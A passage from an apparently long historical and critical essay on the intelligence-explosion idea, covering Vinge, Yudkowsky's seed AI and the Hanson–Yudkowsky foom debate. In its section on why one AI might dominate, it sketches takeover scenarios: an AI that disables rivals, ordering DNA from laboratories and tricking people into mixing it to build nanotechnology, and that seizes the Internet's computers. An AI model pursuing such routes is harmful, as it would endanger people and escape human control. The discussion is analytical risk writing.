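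Vinge presented the remark about an "essential singularity" as Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, but Ulam was less definite about whose idea it was. In the previous sentence he quoted von Neumann directly on whether people will go on valuing science, but here he wrote only that "one conversation" centred on accelerating progress. Either man could have supplied the phrase. Both would have known its mathematical meaning, a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value.

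Ulam's sentence describes the acceleration of technology as a whole, together with the life around it, and mentions no machine or superior mind. Vinge noticed this and said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He made the same distinction in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, where he said that the fundamental cause was technology creating something smarter than human.

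Vinge borrowed the idea of the glut from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book predicted a golden age in which progress comes to an end. Vinge reasoned that design work becomes more complex as hardware improves, so if people could not automate that work, they would have very powerful computers and no way to improve them further. In his 1998 replies he half-seriously proposed a law that software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Under this law, if a thousandfold improvement in hardware raised software effectiveness from 10 to 20 on some scale, the next thousandfold improvement would raise it only to 30. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of software effectiveness.

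Vinge set economic acceleration aside because he thought growth in total research or output could enrich people for a while but would level off unless it produced superhuman minds. His argument leaves out the possibility that a million machines of ordinary human ability could automate much of chip design, which would remove the obstacle he described.

Vinge could reply that a million such machines working together would be a superhuman entity, since he allowed networks to count as one. But in 2005 he wrote that humanity as a whole is already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom". If a large enough group qualifies, then a superhuman entity was already producing the accelerating progress that Ulam reported, and there is little contrast left between progress driven by a superhuman entity and normal progress.

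### The argument from competition

Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He thought competition would also undermine safety rules built into machines, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly inferior to those without them, and people would favour the more dangerous machines.

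Vinge's argument depends on many builders being at nearly the same level. If the leading project stopped, the world would gain only about as much time as its nearest rival needed to catch up, which could be ten years or a month. Elsewhere, Vinge described the outcome as a single awakening, in which "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have woken. The two ideas are compatible, because many builders could contribute to one network that wakes up. But if one builder's computer wakes up, close rivals might have their own a few weeks later, and Vinge did not explain why the first should still matter most.

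It is also unclear what the winner would gain. Better automation is an advantage only while it serves its owner, and Vinge had just said that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. A government that believed him would have no reason to want to be first. It might race anyway if it disbelieved him or could not tell which advance was the dangerous one. Vinge expected the decisive step to surprise perhaps even the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. The argument from competition is therefore strong for governments that do not see the threat, but much weaker for governments in deadly fear of it, which Vinge claimed it covered.

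In 1998 Vinge described a race between two states with military programmes, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence wins for good. The race depends on this belief, which is false or at least untested. The states spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race shortens until both take very big risks in the final hours. Vinge thought this might be an extinction event. Spying keeps either state from building a secure lead, so the danger here comes from how close the programmes are to each other.

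### Earlier and later statements

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the paragraph reproduced in *Singularity*, he first predicted that we will soon create "intelligences greater than our own", using the plural and not mentioning machines. The paragraph is about the limit of prediction. Vinge compared the change to the centre of a black hole and complained that a writer who wanted an intelligible world more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between.

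By 1998 Vinge had reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress harder for people to understand than any before. He did not specify in either claim what kind of thing would be intelligent or how many there would be. He also regretted that "singularity" suggested something becoming infinite, which he had never meant.

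In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge again set out several routes, this time as "what if" questions. He listed Good's paper only under the success of AI research. The other routes were an Internet that becomes intelligent, very successful "fine-grained distributed systems", and intelligence amplification through interfaces or biology. He treated speed separately. A soft takeoff would last years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours. He considered the hard version plausible and even likely, but hoped for the soft one. Amplification might let researchers keep up with events, and he wanted its benefits to reach as many people as possible.

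Later summaries are often narrower. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* credits the *Omni* piece with naming the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine" (Good's phrase) "the Singularity". A website of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's writings carries the 1993 essay as *What is the Singularity?*, with an introduction that mentions only superhuman artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky, by contrast, later sorted theories of the Singularity into schools and put Vinge's and Good's in different ones.

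Vinge was partly responsible for the narrowing. Elon University's profile of him includes a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly in which he called his vision "very narrow" and mentioned only machines as smart as humans that lead to smarter ones. The machine was also easy to remember because Vinge borrowed Good's short account of how one machine leads to a better one for the 1993 essay, and never wrote an equally definite account of how a network or an amplified person would do the same.

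## The Singularity Institute's self-rewriting AI, 1996 to 2008

In Good's and Vinge's accounts, progress came mostly from one mind creating a better one. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to focus on a single program that rewrites its own code. In 1999 he proposed an organisation to build such a program. It was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His 1996 argument, however, was about a whole population of AI researchers, and in 1999 he still wanted an entire industry to share the work.

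### Researchers on faster and faster computers

In November 1996 Yudkowsky posted an argument to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for radical new technology, and Hanson (1996) quoted it in his reply. Yudkowsky argued that computer power doubles every two years, and that once the researchers who design computers are themselves programs running on computers, it doubles every two years of their subjective time. This gives the series that Solomonoff had published eleven years earlier, in which computer power becomes infinite four years after the researchers reach human equivalence.

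The researchers are plural here and in *Staring into the Singularity*, the essay Yudkowsky announced the next day. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), begins with the question of what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In this argument the AIs improve the chips they run on but do not rewrite their own code. It also makes no difference who employs them, since the doublings would come just as fast if fifty rival firms each had some of the researchers and all bought the same chips.

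Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. But Yudkowsky had claimed that he did not need smarter researchers, only a recursive form of Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computer power doubles about every two years. Hanson's more serious objection was that the doubling needed a more detailed argument. A doubling takes two years partly because people have to build factories and test prototypes, and researchers who think a thousand times as fast would have to do all of that in less than 18 hours.

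When he announced the essay, Yudkowsky (1996) said it was meant to show "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In the essay, he advised getting to the Singularity as fast as possible.

### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky (1999) offered *The Plan to Singularity* as the first complete path to smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan centred on creating a "seed AI", a self-rewriting program that would at first be less intelligent than a human. It would use the intelligence gained from each redesign to redesign itself again, until it surpassed people. Vinge had expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building AI, but Yudkowsky expected the opposite.

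He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the construction of devices molecule by molecule, might lead to a war that killed everyone. He set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI and would have preferred 2005.

He argued that one team could not build the AI because a mind was too complex for "any one project with a realistic level of funding". Volunteers would develop its core as open-source software, as programmers around the world had developed Linux. Companies would adopt it to write and correct programs more cheaply, and many private organisations would then try their own ideas. If the AI could learn or improve itself, every computer running it would produce "shareable improvements". Up to this point the plan resembles a distributed explosion, in which everybody gets the gains.

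Yudkowsky's plan still ended with one AI, which he called the Last Program and expected to run on rented supercomputers. He had previously meant to spread it over the Internet, but dropped that idea mainly because the public or the government might oppose it, and a program running on computers everywhere would be a tempting target for regulation. So at least one reason for keeping the final AI in one place was political and unrelated to how it would improve itself.

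After the Institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note that much of the plan was obsolete. The seed AI would still rewrite itself, but a private research team would now design it in three stages, and the project might not need an industry of many developers. He explained that he understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. If it turned out to be harder, the industry would still be a good fallback.

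### How a seed AI would rewrite itself

The process has five steps:

1. The program reads its own source code.
2. It looks for a change that would make some part of the code work better.
3. It tests the change.
4. It runs the improved version in place of the old one.
5. The improved version starts again from the first step.

A program that rewrites itself is recursively self-improving only if its changes make it better at finding further changes. Getting better at recognising speech, for example, would not count.

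It is not obvious why a program less intelligent than a human should be able to improve its own code. Yudkowsky answered that source code is an AI's natural environment. People have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing equivalent for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. That may explain why a program could search through code quickly, but a programmer also has to know what the code is for. The best example of a seed AI he could name was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design. Eurisko never set off an intelligence explosion, so it had at most some of what a seed AI needs. According to LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry from when the Institute still had its original name, several organisations were trying to build seed AIs, but no existing ones were known.

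The program would also have many parts. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, described general intelligence as a system of interdependent, specialised processes on five levels, from code up to deliberation. Vinge had likewise pictured a superhuman mind as many smaller ones. If the parts depend on one another, a change that improves one can make another worse, which makes the third step harder.

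The testing also has to cover what the program is trying to do. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design of a benevolent AI, which he called "Friendly". His chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *Artificial Intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), added that such an AI would have to rewrite itself repeatedly without changing its goal. He pointed out that engineers could already prove a chip with 155 million transistors correct, with a person choosing the intermediate steps of the proof and a program checking them. An AI might be able to do both jobs and so make large changes to itself very reliably.

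A proof of this kind can show that the new version has the same target as the old one, but not that the target was right. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified a hundred photographs it had not seen. It then failed the Pentagon's own tests, because the researchers had photographed the tanks only on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise cloud. An AI that tested its revisions under the conditions in which people had developed it could make the same kind of mistake, and by the time conditions changed it might be too powerful to correct.

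### What the seed AI adds to Good's argument

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that far surpasses everyone, and he said little about what people would do before they had one. A seed AI can start below human level and make part of the progress from there itself. It can also improve without new equipment, so nobody has to build or pay for the next version.

The difference between rewriting oneself and designing a successor is smaller than it looks, though. If the program saves version 2 as a separate file and runs it alongside version 1, the design work is the same, but there are now two machines, as in Good's account. People would call a long series of versions one machine if each kept the aims of the last and only one ran at a time. Yudkowsky's design for a Friendly AI requires each version to keep the same aims, but nothing in the five steps requires that only one run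 at a time. An AI that could run ten thousand copies of itself would have good reason to do so if the copies helped it find improvements.

The Institute's later summaries credit Good with the self-rewriting version of the argument. On his website, Yudkowsky explained "intelligence explosion" as Good's term for the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter still. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good's proposal that machines would one day be able to "make themselves smarter". Good mentioned this only as an answer to the objection that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one.

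The first of the five steps also depends on the AI's code showing how the AI works. In 2008 Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque because their users have no idea how the networks reach their decisions, and he did not think they could easily be made more transparent. An AI that consists mostly of such a network has little readable design to revise. The usual way to improve it is to train another network, which makes the process more like Good's succession of machines.

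### The comparison with Fermi's reactor

Many people doubted an intelligence explosion because AI research had progressed so slowly. Yudkowsky answered them with the story of Fermi's reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile.

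On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod, which absorbed neutrons, a little at a time. At each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3.25 in the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and this time the radiation kept rising. It doubled every two minutes, and he let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to increase about 16,000 times.

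By then k was only 1.0006. A neutron lasted about a tenth of a second on average, so there were 1,200 generations in two minutes, and 1.0006 multiplied by itself 1,200 times is about 2. The average was that long only because a few neutrons are released late. A hundred fissions release 242 neutrons almost at once and 1.58 more about ten seconds later. If the pile had reached the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

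Yudkowsky concluded that we can infer little about the speed of a finished AI from the speed of AI research, just as physicists could infer little about the speed of the reaction from their years of work on the pile. He also concluded that steady work can have a sudden result, as it did when the physicists slowly added material. For an AI, it makes a huge difference whether one self-improvement triggers an average of 0.9994 others or 1.0006.

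That difference takes a long time to appear. At 0.9994 the chain eventually dies out, but by then a single improvement has led to nearly 1,700 in all. If human researchers kept making improvements, each improvement would start another such chain, and the rate of progress would level off at more than a thousand times the human rate. The radiation in Fermi's pile levelled off in the same way while k was below 1. Good would have called this progress explosive under his 1962 definition, even though its rate stops rising.

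At 1.0006 the chain runs away, but its speed depends on how long each generation takes. If an AI needed a day to find, test and install each improvement, its rate of improvement would take more than three years to double. Yudkowsky expected each generation to be very short because transistors are much faster than neurons. That expectation is reasonable if the AI only has to think about its code, but not if it has to run long experiments to find out which changes work.

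The comparison also assumes, among other things, that later improvements are about as large as earlier ones. Suppose each improvement triggers two more, each a third as large as the one that triggered it. The number of improvements grows without limit, yet all of them together add up to only three times the first.

Another assumption is that k stays above 1. Each neutron in the pile meets about as much uranium as the one before it, but an AI will probably make its easiest improvements first. If k began at 1.0006 and fell by one millionth in each generation, it would reach 1 after 600 generations. By then the rate of improvement would have risen by only about 20 per cent, and afterwards it would fall.

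The value of k could also rise, because an AI may get better at finding improvements, while neutrons never get better at splitting atoms. The reactor analogy doesn't show which effect is stronger, and Yudkowsky himself called it loose. Five years later, in his report on the economics of an intelligence explosion, he quoted a 2010 survey that found "a notable lack of models" of how one could occur.

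### Three schools of thought about the Singularity

Yudkowsky (2007) also used the reactor comparison in trying to distinguish Good's idea from others called the "Singularity". His essay for the Institute's blog, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, gave each school a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
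| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after that | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and progress runs at the speed of transistors | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

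The core claims support one another, but he thought the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's Law to 2099 and expect smarter-than-human AI somewhere along the way. She contradicts the event horizon claim, because she claims to know what happens after that AI arrives. She also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because her curve continues at the pace that human engineers set.

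The division shows that Good's argument does not need Kurzweil's growth curves. If chips stopped improving, people who had used chip progress to predict when AI would arrive would lose the basis for their forecasts, but a program that could improve its own code could still do so.

The division into three schools classifies ideas better than authors. Vinge also expected superhuman minds to create better ones in less and less time, which is the central claim of the third school. Yudkowsky himself drew on all three schools in 1996: he wrote of a regular doubling of computer power, minds that people could not comprehend, and smarter beings that invent still smarter ones.

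Yudkowsky's example of the explosion in the essay involves human beings rather than an AI. He asked what people would do if brain–computer interfaces made them more intelligent, and guessed that they would design the next generation of interfaces. Presumably many people would do this work, so an intelligence explosion as he defined it in 2007 didn't have to take place in one machine.

### Why one AI?

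In his 2008 chapter, most of which he had written by 2006, Yudkowsky nearly always writes about "the AI", in the singular. This is partly because of the mechanism he describes. He wrote that as it becomes smarter "the AI can rewrite its existing cognitive functions to work even better", and it is natural to picture one program with one body of code. But feedback alone cannot explain the focus on one AI, because it is also present in the 1999 plan, where many organisations improve the same software, and in the 2007 essay, where people improve their interfaces.

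The practical aim better explains the focus on a single AI. Yudkowsky sorted ways of reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. He dismissed plans that need everyone, and thought that plans that need a majority can work but take decades. He usually preferred plans that a small group can carry out, because he thought it was "vastly easier to obtain one hundred million dollars of funding" than to change world politics. A small group might build one safe AI, but it could hardly ensure that everyone else's was safe too.

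Building one safe AI is enough only if that AI can protect people from all the others. Yudkowsky therefore described a "first-mover effect", in which the outcome depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold. For this to hold, the first AI must be able to wipe out humanity if it is hostile and to protect people from later AIs if it is Friendly. The second condition is harder to meet. Elsewhere in the chapter he observed that weapons tend to need much less sophistication than defences. Guns, for example, came centuries before bullet-proof vests. He could reply that the first AI would not need a defence if it stopped anyone from building a rival, but then it would need control over everyone who might try.

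The threshold need not involve self-improvement. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI does improve itself to superintelligence within weeks, while no other project is close. In another, two AIs are almost level. One solves protein folding three days before the other, gets nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to disable it. In a third, the first AI to take over the Internet's computers stops other AIs from using them. He thought a sudden jump could also come from outside, if a promising demonstration attracted $100 million that paid for a thousand times as much computing power.

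The example with the six-hour lead depends on turning intelligence into physical power very fast. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, then pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The resulting proteins form a crude machine that can build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week. He had just warned that every added detail makes a story less likely, yet each step here has to work on nearly the first attempt, because a single failed mixture would use up far more than six hours.

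He gave three reasons for assuming that an AI could make very large jumps in intelligence. He thought such jumps were probable, he called the assumption conservative, and he said it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand. Only the first reason is a prediction. The other two would justify planning for a sudden jump even if it were fairly unlikely. His conclusion that "the first AI must be Friendly" also combined prediction with precaution, since he added that if no sharp jumps occurred, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly instead.

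Yudkowsky argued that preparing for a single winner would not be wasted if many AIs emerged instead, because a bridge strong enough for trucks will also carry cars. This is a good argument about how to design an AI, but a weaker one about how people should organise the work. In the world of many AIs that he described, researchers learn from one another's successes, and the law might require them to report how they keep their systems safe. A team that believes only the first AI counts has a reason to hurry and keep its methods secret. Preparing for a single winner could therefore reduce the openness that people would need if there turned out to be many.

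Yudkowsky's aim of one powerful protector also predates the worry about unfriendly AI that he set out in 2008. In 1999 he defined the goal as "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", which allowed for more than one, and the catastrophe he had in mind was a war fought with nanotechnology. Being first became much more important once he thought the AI itself might be the catastrophe, because a second AI can't undo the damage if the first has killed everybody.

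In a long blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, Yudkowsky defended the view that a single AI could outrun everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The Institute did not always assume a single machine, however. Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter that describes several possible paths to an intelligence explosion, declined to assume that early AIs would be "geographically local".

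## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on whether one project can pull ahead

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. This was the first sustained dispute over whether a single machine would drive the intelligence explosion. Hanson accepted that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, with almost unprecedented impact, but he doubted that the gains would stay within one project.

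Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", or "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, quotes his definition. "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the AI would become so much smarter than anything else around that it could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. He thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10 per cent, which probably understated Yudkowsky's estimate, since Yudkowsky called a foom likely.

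### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, that has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well. Other tools sometimes do this too, as when better steel makes better lathes and better lathes make better steelworks. UberTool plans to spend millions improving its tools in private until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

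Hanson's real-life example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, e-mail, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. Hanson thought the conditions for a takeoff were nearly ideal, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

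Hanson concluded that most tools need a few key insights and also thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. If UberTool's plan was unreasonable, he asked, why was it reasonable to expect the same from a small team of AI minds, or from one?

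Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A computer might give its users a 10 per cent advantage on various problems, some of which involved computers, but people still had to do most of the work. In terms of his reactor comparison, k was below 1. He wrote that the situation would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky arranged causes in five levels to explain how AI differs from Engelbart's tools. The top level is evolution, which designed the brain. Below it are the brain, which does the thinking; methods such as science, which direct the thinking; the knowledge this produces, such as how much weight steel can bear; and the particular problems people use that knowledge on, such as building a bridge. A change at one level affects everything below it. Engelbart's tools left the brain as it was, whereas an AI could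 redesign the system that does its thinking.

This explains well why Engelbart's team did not speed up, but only partly why an AI would keep its lead. If the mouse had raised its users' IQ, and a rival had bought one, taken it apart and copied it, other laboratories would have had the same advantage within a few months. Yudkowsky partly acknowledged this when he mentioned that much of what Engelbart's team learned was hard to keep from others.

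Engelbart's team did not take off, but the computer industry as a whole has used computers to design better computers for decades. This resembles UberTool's plan, except that the results did not stay in one firm.

### Whether farming and industry are good precedents

Hanson based his argument on earlier accelerations. Farming and industry each made the economy grow far faster, and the groups that adopted them first gained a great deal. But the gap between winners and losers was much smaller than at the origin of life, when one form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other. Hanson attributed the smaller gap mainly to information leaking much more easily between people, in part because they share more standards.

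Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if competitors can copy one another or need one another's products. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added several factors. He cared most about "recursivity", roughly the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson could not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

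Yudkowsky preferred to compare AI with the human brain, which let our ancestors pull ahead of chimpanzees. Hanson answered that the species boundary had kept useful genes from reaching the chimpanzees, whereas people pick up one another's innovations through imitation and conversation. He asked what barrier would keep one AI's innovations from spreading.

Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. He argued that an intelligence explosion would come mainly from changes to the AI's own mind, and that even if AIs traded these improvements, humans could not install them in their own brains. This is a reason to expect machines to outpace people, but it doesn't show that one machine would outpace the others. Hanson asked again why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the rest.

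Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to use the past to predict the future. Yudkowsky argued that a trend is reliable only while its causes stay the same. Human engineers produced Moore's Law, so if minds that ran a million times as fast took over the work, progress ought to speed up, though he would not say by how much. Hanson replied that any prediction about something new has to rely on ideas drawn from something old. His ideas came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had developed most of his own himself.

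Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's ideas about innovation. Yudkowsky had distinguished ordinary innovations from the rare ones that change the process of innovation itself. Evolution produced cats without changing how evolution works, but sex did change it, by letting natural selection try new combinations of genes. Science has changed how people think, though no scientist has yet rewritten a brain. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could redesign every part of its own thinking to break with everything that had happened since life began.

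Hanson reasoned that, on this theory, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates much more than farming or industry did, but in his figures all three had effects of similar size. He also did not think writing could explain farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little to help grow crops. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

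Yudkowsky said Hanson had read too much into the theory. He argued that growth in numbers is a poor measure of better design. If a new kind of wolf is 20 per cent better at hunting but needs 10 per cent more energy, it may displace the old kind and leave fewer wolves overall. He is right about the wolves, but if changes to the process of innovation need not show up in growth rates, past growth is no evidence that the next such change will be explosive. That left Yudkowsky with the argument from mechanism, and he claimed only that it could settle easy, qualitative questions.

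### Cascades, insights and recursion

Yudkowsky offered several mechanisms that could make progress jump. One is a cascade, in which each change makes the next possible. Farming allowed regular trade, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. He thought a similar cascade had occurred among our ancestors, with a better grasp of other minds leading to language, language to politics, and politics to an advantage for those who could outwit others. Evolution did not have to speed up, because each step happened to make another one easy.

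Yudkowsky also pointed to insights, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Programmers with insights into intelligence might suddenly outdo those without them. Hanson agreed that broad insights give a permanent advantage but thought they were rare compared with narrow ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly argues that most innovation consists of many small advances, and that academic progress, measured by citations to each paper, is not "lumpy" in any field.

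Citations are weak evidence here, since they measure how many researchers used a result, not how much it helped them. But it is also doubtful that big insights give a project a lasting lead. A rival could learn the central idea of calculus in an afternoon and start using it the next day, but would need much longer to copy ten thousand small improvements to a firm's software. So on Hanson's view of innovation, it is harder for one project to leap ahead, but it might be easier for a leading project to stay ahead.

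Yudkowsky put the most weight on recursion, but most of the evidence he gave for it came from cases where it failed. For example, a compiler that rewrites its own code might become 20 per cent faster and use the time it saves to look for more speed. The next version might be 24 per cent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 per cent, but the total gain would never exceed 25 per cent.

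Lenat's Eurisko had a tighter loop of self-improvement, because its rules of thumb could change other rules of thumb, including the ones that made the changes. It became champion of Traveller, a war game about space fleets, without having played a human before. But it ran out of improvements, even with Lenat pruning its rules. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked the abstract insight that lets people search efficiently.

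Yudkowsky concluded that recursive self-improvement produces almost nothing below some threshold and a sudden, explosive takeoff ("foom") above it, and that only a narrow range of values would produce a gradual takeoff. Eurisko fits the claim about what happens below the threshold, but no program had yet produced a foom.

### What one AI could copy from another

Later in the debate, Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to Hanson's question about what would keep innovations from spreading. In passages that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes, he pointed out that AI projects of the time had almost nothing to trade. A chess programmer could obtain a database of games, but nobody sold learned concepts that an engineer could plug into a new system. He thought that even two AIs with the same design might find it hard to share what they had learned. If each saw an apple for the first time, formed its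 own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Improvements to the code would be hard to share for similar reasons.

Hanson thought this variety was a sign that the field was young. New technologies first appear in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on a few that work. Once AI did the same, firms could easily copy and sell parts. He also thought intelligence was mostly a stock of knowledge too large for one small project to produce alone.

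After Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world by hand. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's contents. Yudkowsky proposed testing any such system by replacing all its English names with random labels and seeing what it could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc might only be able to count and do some simple logic.

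Hanson thought machine intelligence would most likely come from detailed scans of human brains run on computers, which would also be the easiest kind to copy. He expected firms to train these "emulations", make millions of copies and shut them down when better-trained ones came along. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, replied that an owner who could make a million workers accept this would have remarkable control over them, and that a government with a six-month lead might use the same control to create a singleton. Hanson answered that lenders already repossess cars without bringing about a totalitarian world. Shulman's scenario is important because one power could end up in charge without any machine rewriting itself or even being smarter than a person.

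### The 2011 debate and the 2013 report

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. The recurring image was "a brain in a box in a basement" that comes to outthink humanity. Yudkowsky had already suggested that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human one. If so, an AI could improve enormously just by finding better algorithms, and people nearby might never notice, whereas an AI that needed a warehouse full of computers would have to buy or steal them. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson wrote after the debate that successes in AI come when hardware is cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. He also conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong form.

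In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky insisted that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general speedup of technology or the economy. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers running emulations could do skilled human work, and found that it might double within months. But every worker in the model is about as clever as a person, so the model cannot show whether a mind smarter than all of us would invent a still smarter one.

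Conversely, an AI might grow steadily more intelligent for a year but barely change world output, if its owners used it only to prove theorems.

One of the three possible outcomes Yudkowsky described was an "intelligence fizzle", in which further gains require so much work that improvement soon stops. He supposed that an AI's gain might rise only with the logarithm of the work it puts in. With base-ten logarithms, a million units of work would bring a gain of 6, and adding those 6 to the million would raise the gain to about 6.000003.

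Yudkowsky used "intelligence combustion" for his rough version of Hanson's view, which Hanson had not confirmed. In this version, growth stays exponential and speeds up gradually as AIs become cheaper, and no single AI matters much compared with an economy of seven billion people. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI uses its gains to give itself a larger, faster or better-designed brain. People have never been able to do that, so Yudkowsky expected the AI's growth to be much steeper than anything in human history.

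These outcomes combine how strong the feedback is with how many AIs take part. He acknowledged that they merged several dimensions that might vary independently.

The report's section "Local versus Distributed Intelligence Explosions" deals with the second question. It starts with the puzzle of why the leading country does not draw further and further ahead of the others, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that knowledge crosses borders, and gave China's growth as an example.

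Yudkowsky sketched an extremely local takeoff in which the projects are secretive and their AIs are too different to exchange much. Hanson had pressed him in 2008 about the spread of improvements, and Yudkowsky later included it as a variable in his own account, though he still expected large enough returns to outweigh it.

### Hanson's question in 2014

Hanson had not seen the report until a reader mentioned it in 2014. He took the section to confirm that Yudkowsky's case depended on architecture, the overall design of an AI. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

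Reading Bostrom's new book on superintelligence prompted Hanson to put his objection as simply as he could. To take over the world, a project has to innovate faster than everyone else put together. The rest of the world is already trying as hard as it can, so what would give one small project such an advantage? If better software makes it easier to write more software, that should help outsiders nearly as much as insiders. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them.

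Hanson compared the idea that one project could pull ahead to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but a person who had heard that it was coming and that it involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make the whole town obey him.

The objection slightly overstates what a secretive project would have to achieve. The project could use everything that others publish and add its own discoveries, so it would not have to outdo the world from scratch. But its lead would be small at first. If it produced a thousandth of the world's progress and hid all of it for ten years, it would be less than four days ahead. To get much further ahead, it would need its private share of progress to grow very quickly, and Hanson found that part of Yudkowsky's argument unsupported.

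The blacksmith is also only one possible comparison. No single inventor used industry to take over the world, but European states used it to bring much of the world under their rule. Hanson's history is therefore much less reassuring about the risk of one continent dominating the others than about the risk of one person or firm doing so.

### Christiano's definition by world output

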